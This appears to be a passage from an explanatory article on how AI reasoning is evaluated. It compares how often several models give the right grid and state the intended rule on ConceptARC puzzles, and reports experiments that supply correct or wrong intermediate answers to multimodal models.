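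| Solver | Right grid | Right grid and intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | 55% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 44% |
| People | 73% | 54% to 68% |

Gemini's lead over Claude disappears when the rule is counted as well as the answer. The range for people is wide because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify 19 per cent of the rules people gave with their right answers. People did about as well as o3 if none of those was the intended rule, but were more than ten points ahead if the unclassified rules matched the intended rule as often as the classified ones.

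The people saw pictures and the models saw numbers, so people might also have used the numbers if they had been given them. When the models had to work from pictures, counting the rules they stated raised their scores instead of lowering them. o3 produced only 29 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent, and Gemini produced 6 per cent correctly but stated the rule for 24 per cent. They often identified the rule but got the size of the grid wrong or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

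A model may not have used the rule it states, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model gave with it, and found that it did in over 90 per cent of cases. These included wrong grids. A rule that matches a wrong grid is better evidence that the model used it than a rule that matches a right one, because the model could have made many other mistakes.

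The means also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues gave 48 of the test grids to o3 three times each. Its answers were all right or all wrong on 81 per cent of them, but its rule stayed in the same category on only 54 per cent. So it doesn't make much sense to speak of *the* means by which o3 solves a particular puzzle, though the overall share of each kind of rule hardly changed between runs.

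Among rules that fitted the examples, the intended ones led to a right answer on the test grid, a new case, more often than unintended ones. The published percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule 275 times and got 264 of those grids right, or 96 per cent. It stated an unintended rule 137 times and got 76 right, or 55 per cent. The figures for Gemini are almost the same, at 95 and 54 per cent, and Claude's are 77 and 36 per cent. Checking only whether a rule fitted the examples would miss this large difference. Some of the difference may be due to the puzzles, because models may state unintended rules more often on harder ones.

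### Ten grids instead of one

All three models are now out of date. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models whose parameters anyone can download. They wrote programs to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They gave each puzzle ten test grids, so that a solver with the wrong rule would have more chances to fail, but they didn't score the rules that models stated.

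The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. An evaluator who took one success as proof of the ability would credit the model with about four times as many puzzles as one who required all ten.

The 23 per cent is low, but if the model had an independent 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. Its successes come in clusters, which suggests that it has a reliable method for some puzzles and not for others. One failure doesn't show that it lacks the rule, because a solver that knows the rule and applies it correctly 95 per cent of the time will get all ten grids right in only 60 per cent of puzzles.

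Instead of counting means by asking a model for its rule, evaluators can test the model on more cases and let the bad rules fail. They then don't have to judge whether the model stated its rule honestly or what the designers intended. But they can test only the cases that somebody thought to include. Claude's rule for finding the lowest shape in a stack was to pick the colour that filled the least of the area it spanned. Beger and colleagues say this would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle. We can tell that it will fail on a stack where the lowest shape is solid, but only because we know the rule.

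Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combine the two approaches in *PotARCin*. They treat each puzzle as a small skill. Producing the new grid is only one use of that skill, so they also test other operations that someone who understood the rule should be able to perform.

### When wrong steps help

Evaluators can also interfere with the steps. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, divided ten image and video tasks into smaller questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. For instance, to add up the dice in a photograph, a model has to read each die first. They tested 12 models on the questions that depend on earlier ones. The prompt included correct answers to the earlier questions in some runs, wrong answers in others, and no answers in the rest.

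| Kind of question | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% |

Without help, the models score lowest on cognitive questions, which call for reasoning. When they are given correct earlier answers, they do better on cognitive questions than on spatial or temporal ones. Over half of their reasoning mistakes therefore seem to come from earlier ones. The 41 per cent would mislead someone who planned to give a model reliable information and have it draw conclusions.

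Wrong earlier answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial questions, as we would expect if the models used them. But on cognitive questions, ten of the 12 did better with wrong earlier answers than with none, although a model that simply reasoned from those answers should have done worse. Perhaps the earlier questions helped by showing how to break up the problem, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also picked the wrong answers at random, so the models may have ignored some as implausible.

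The experiment doesn't show which steps a model takes without help. Hu, Potetz and colleagues changed the prompt, not the model's own reasoning, and they chose the steps themselves. A model might normally reach the answer through different steps and still benefit from being shown these.

Scoring each step separately also doesn't show which step matters most. Supplying the single most useful answer gave 84 per cent of the improvement from supplying them all, but this was rarely the answer the model was worst at finding. On tasks with many steps, correcting the most useful step gave 76 per cent of the full improvement, while correcting the lowest-scoring step gave only 36 per cent.
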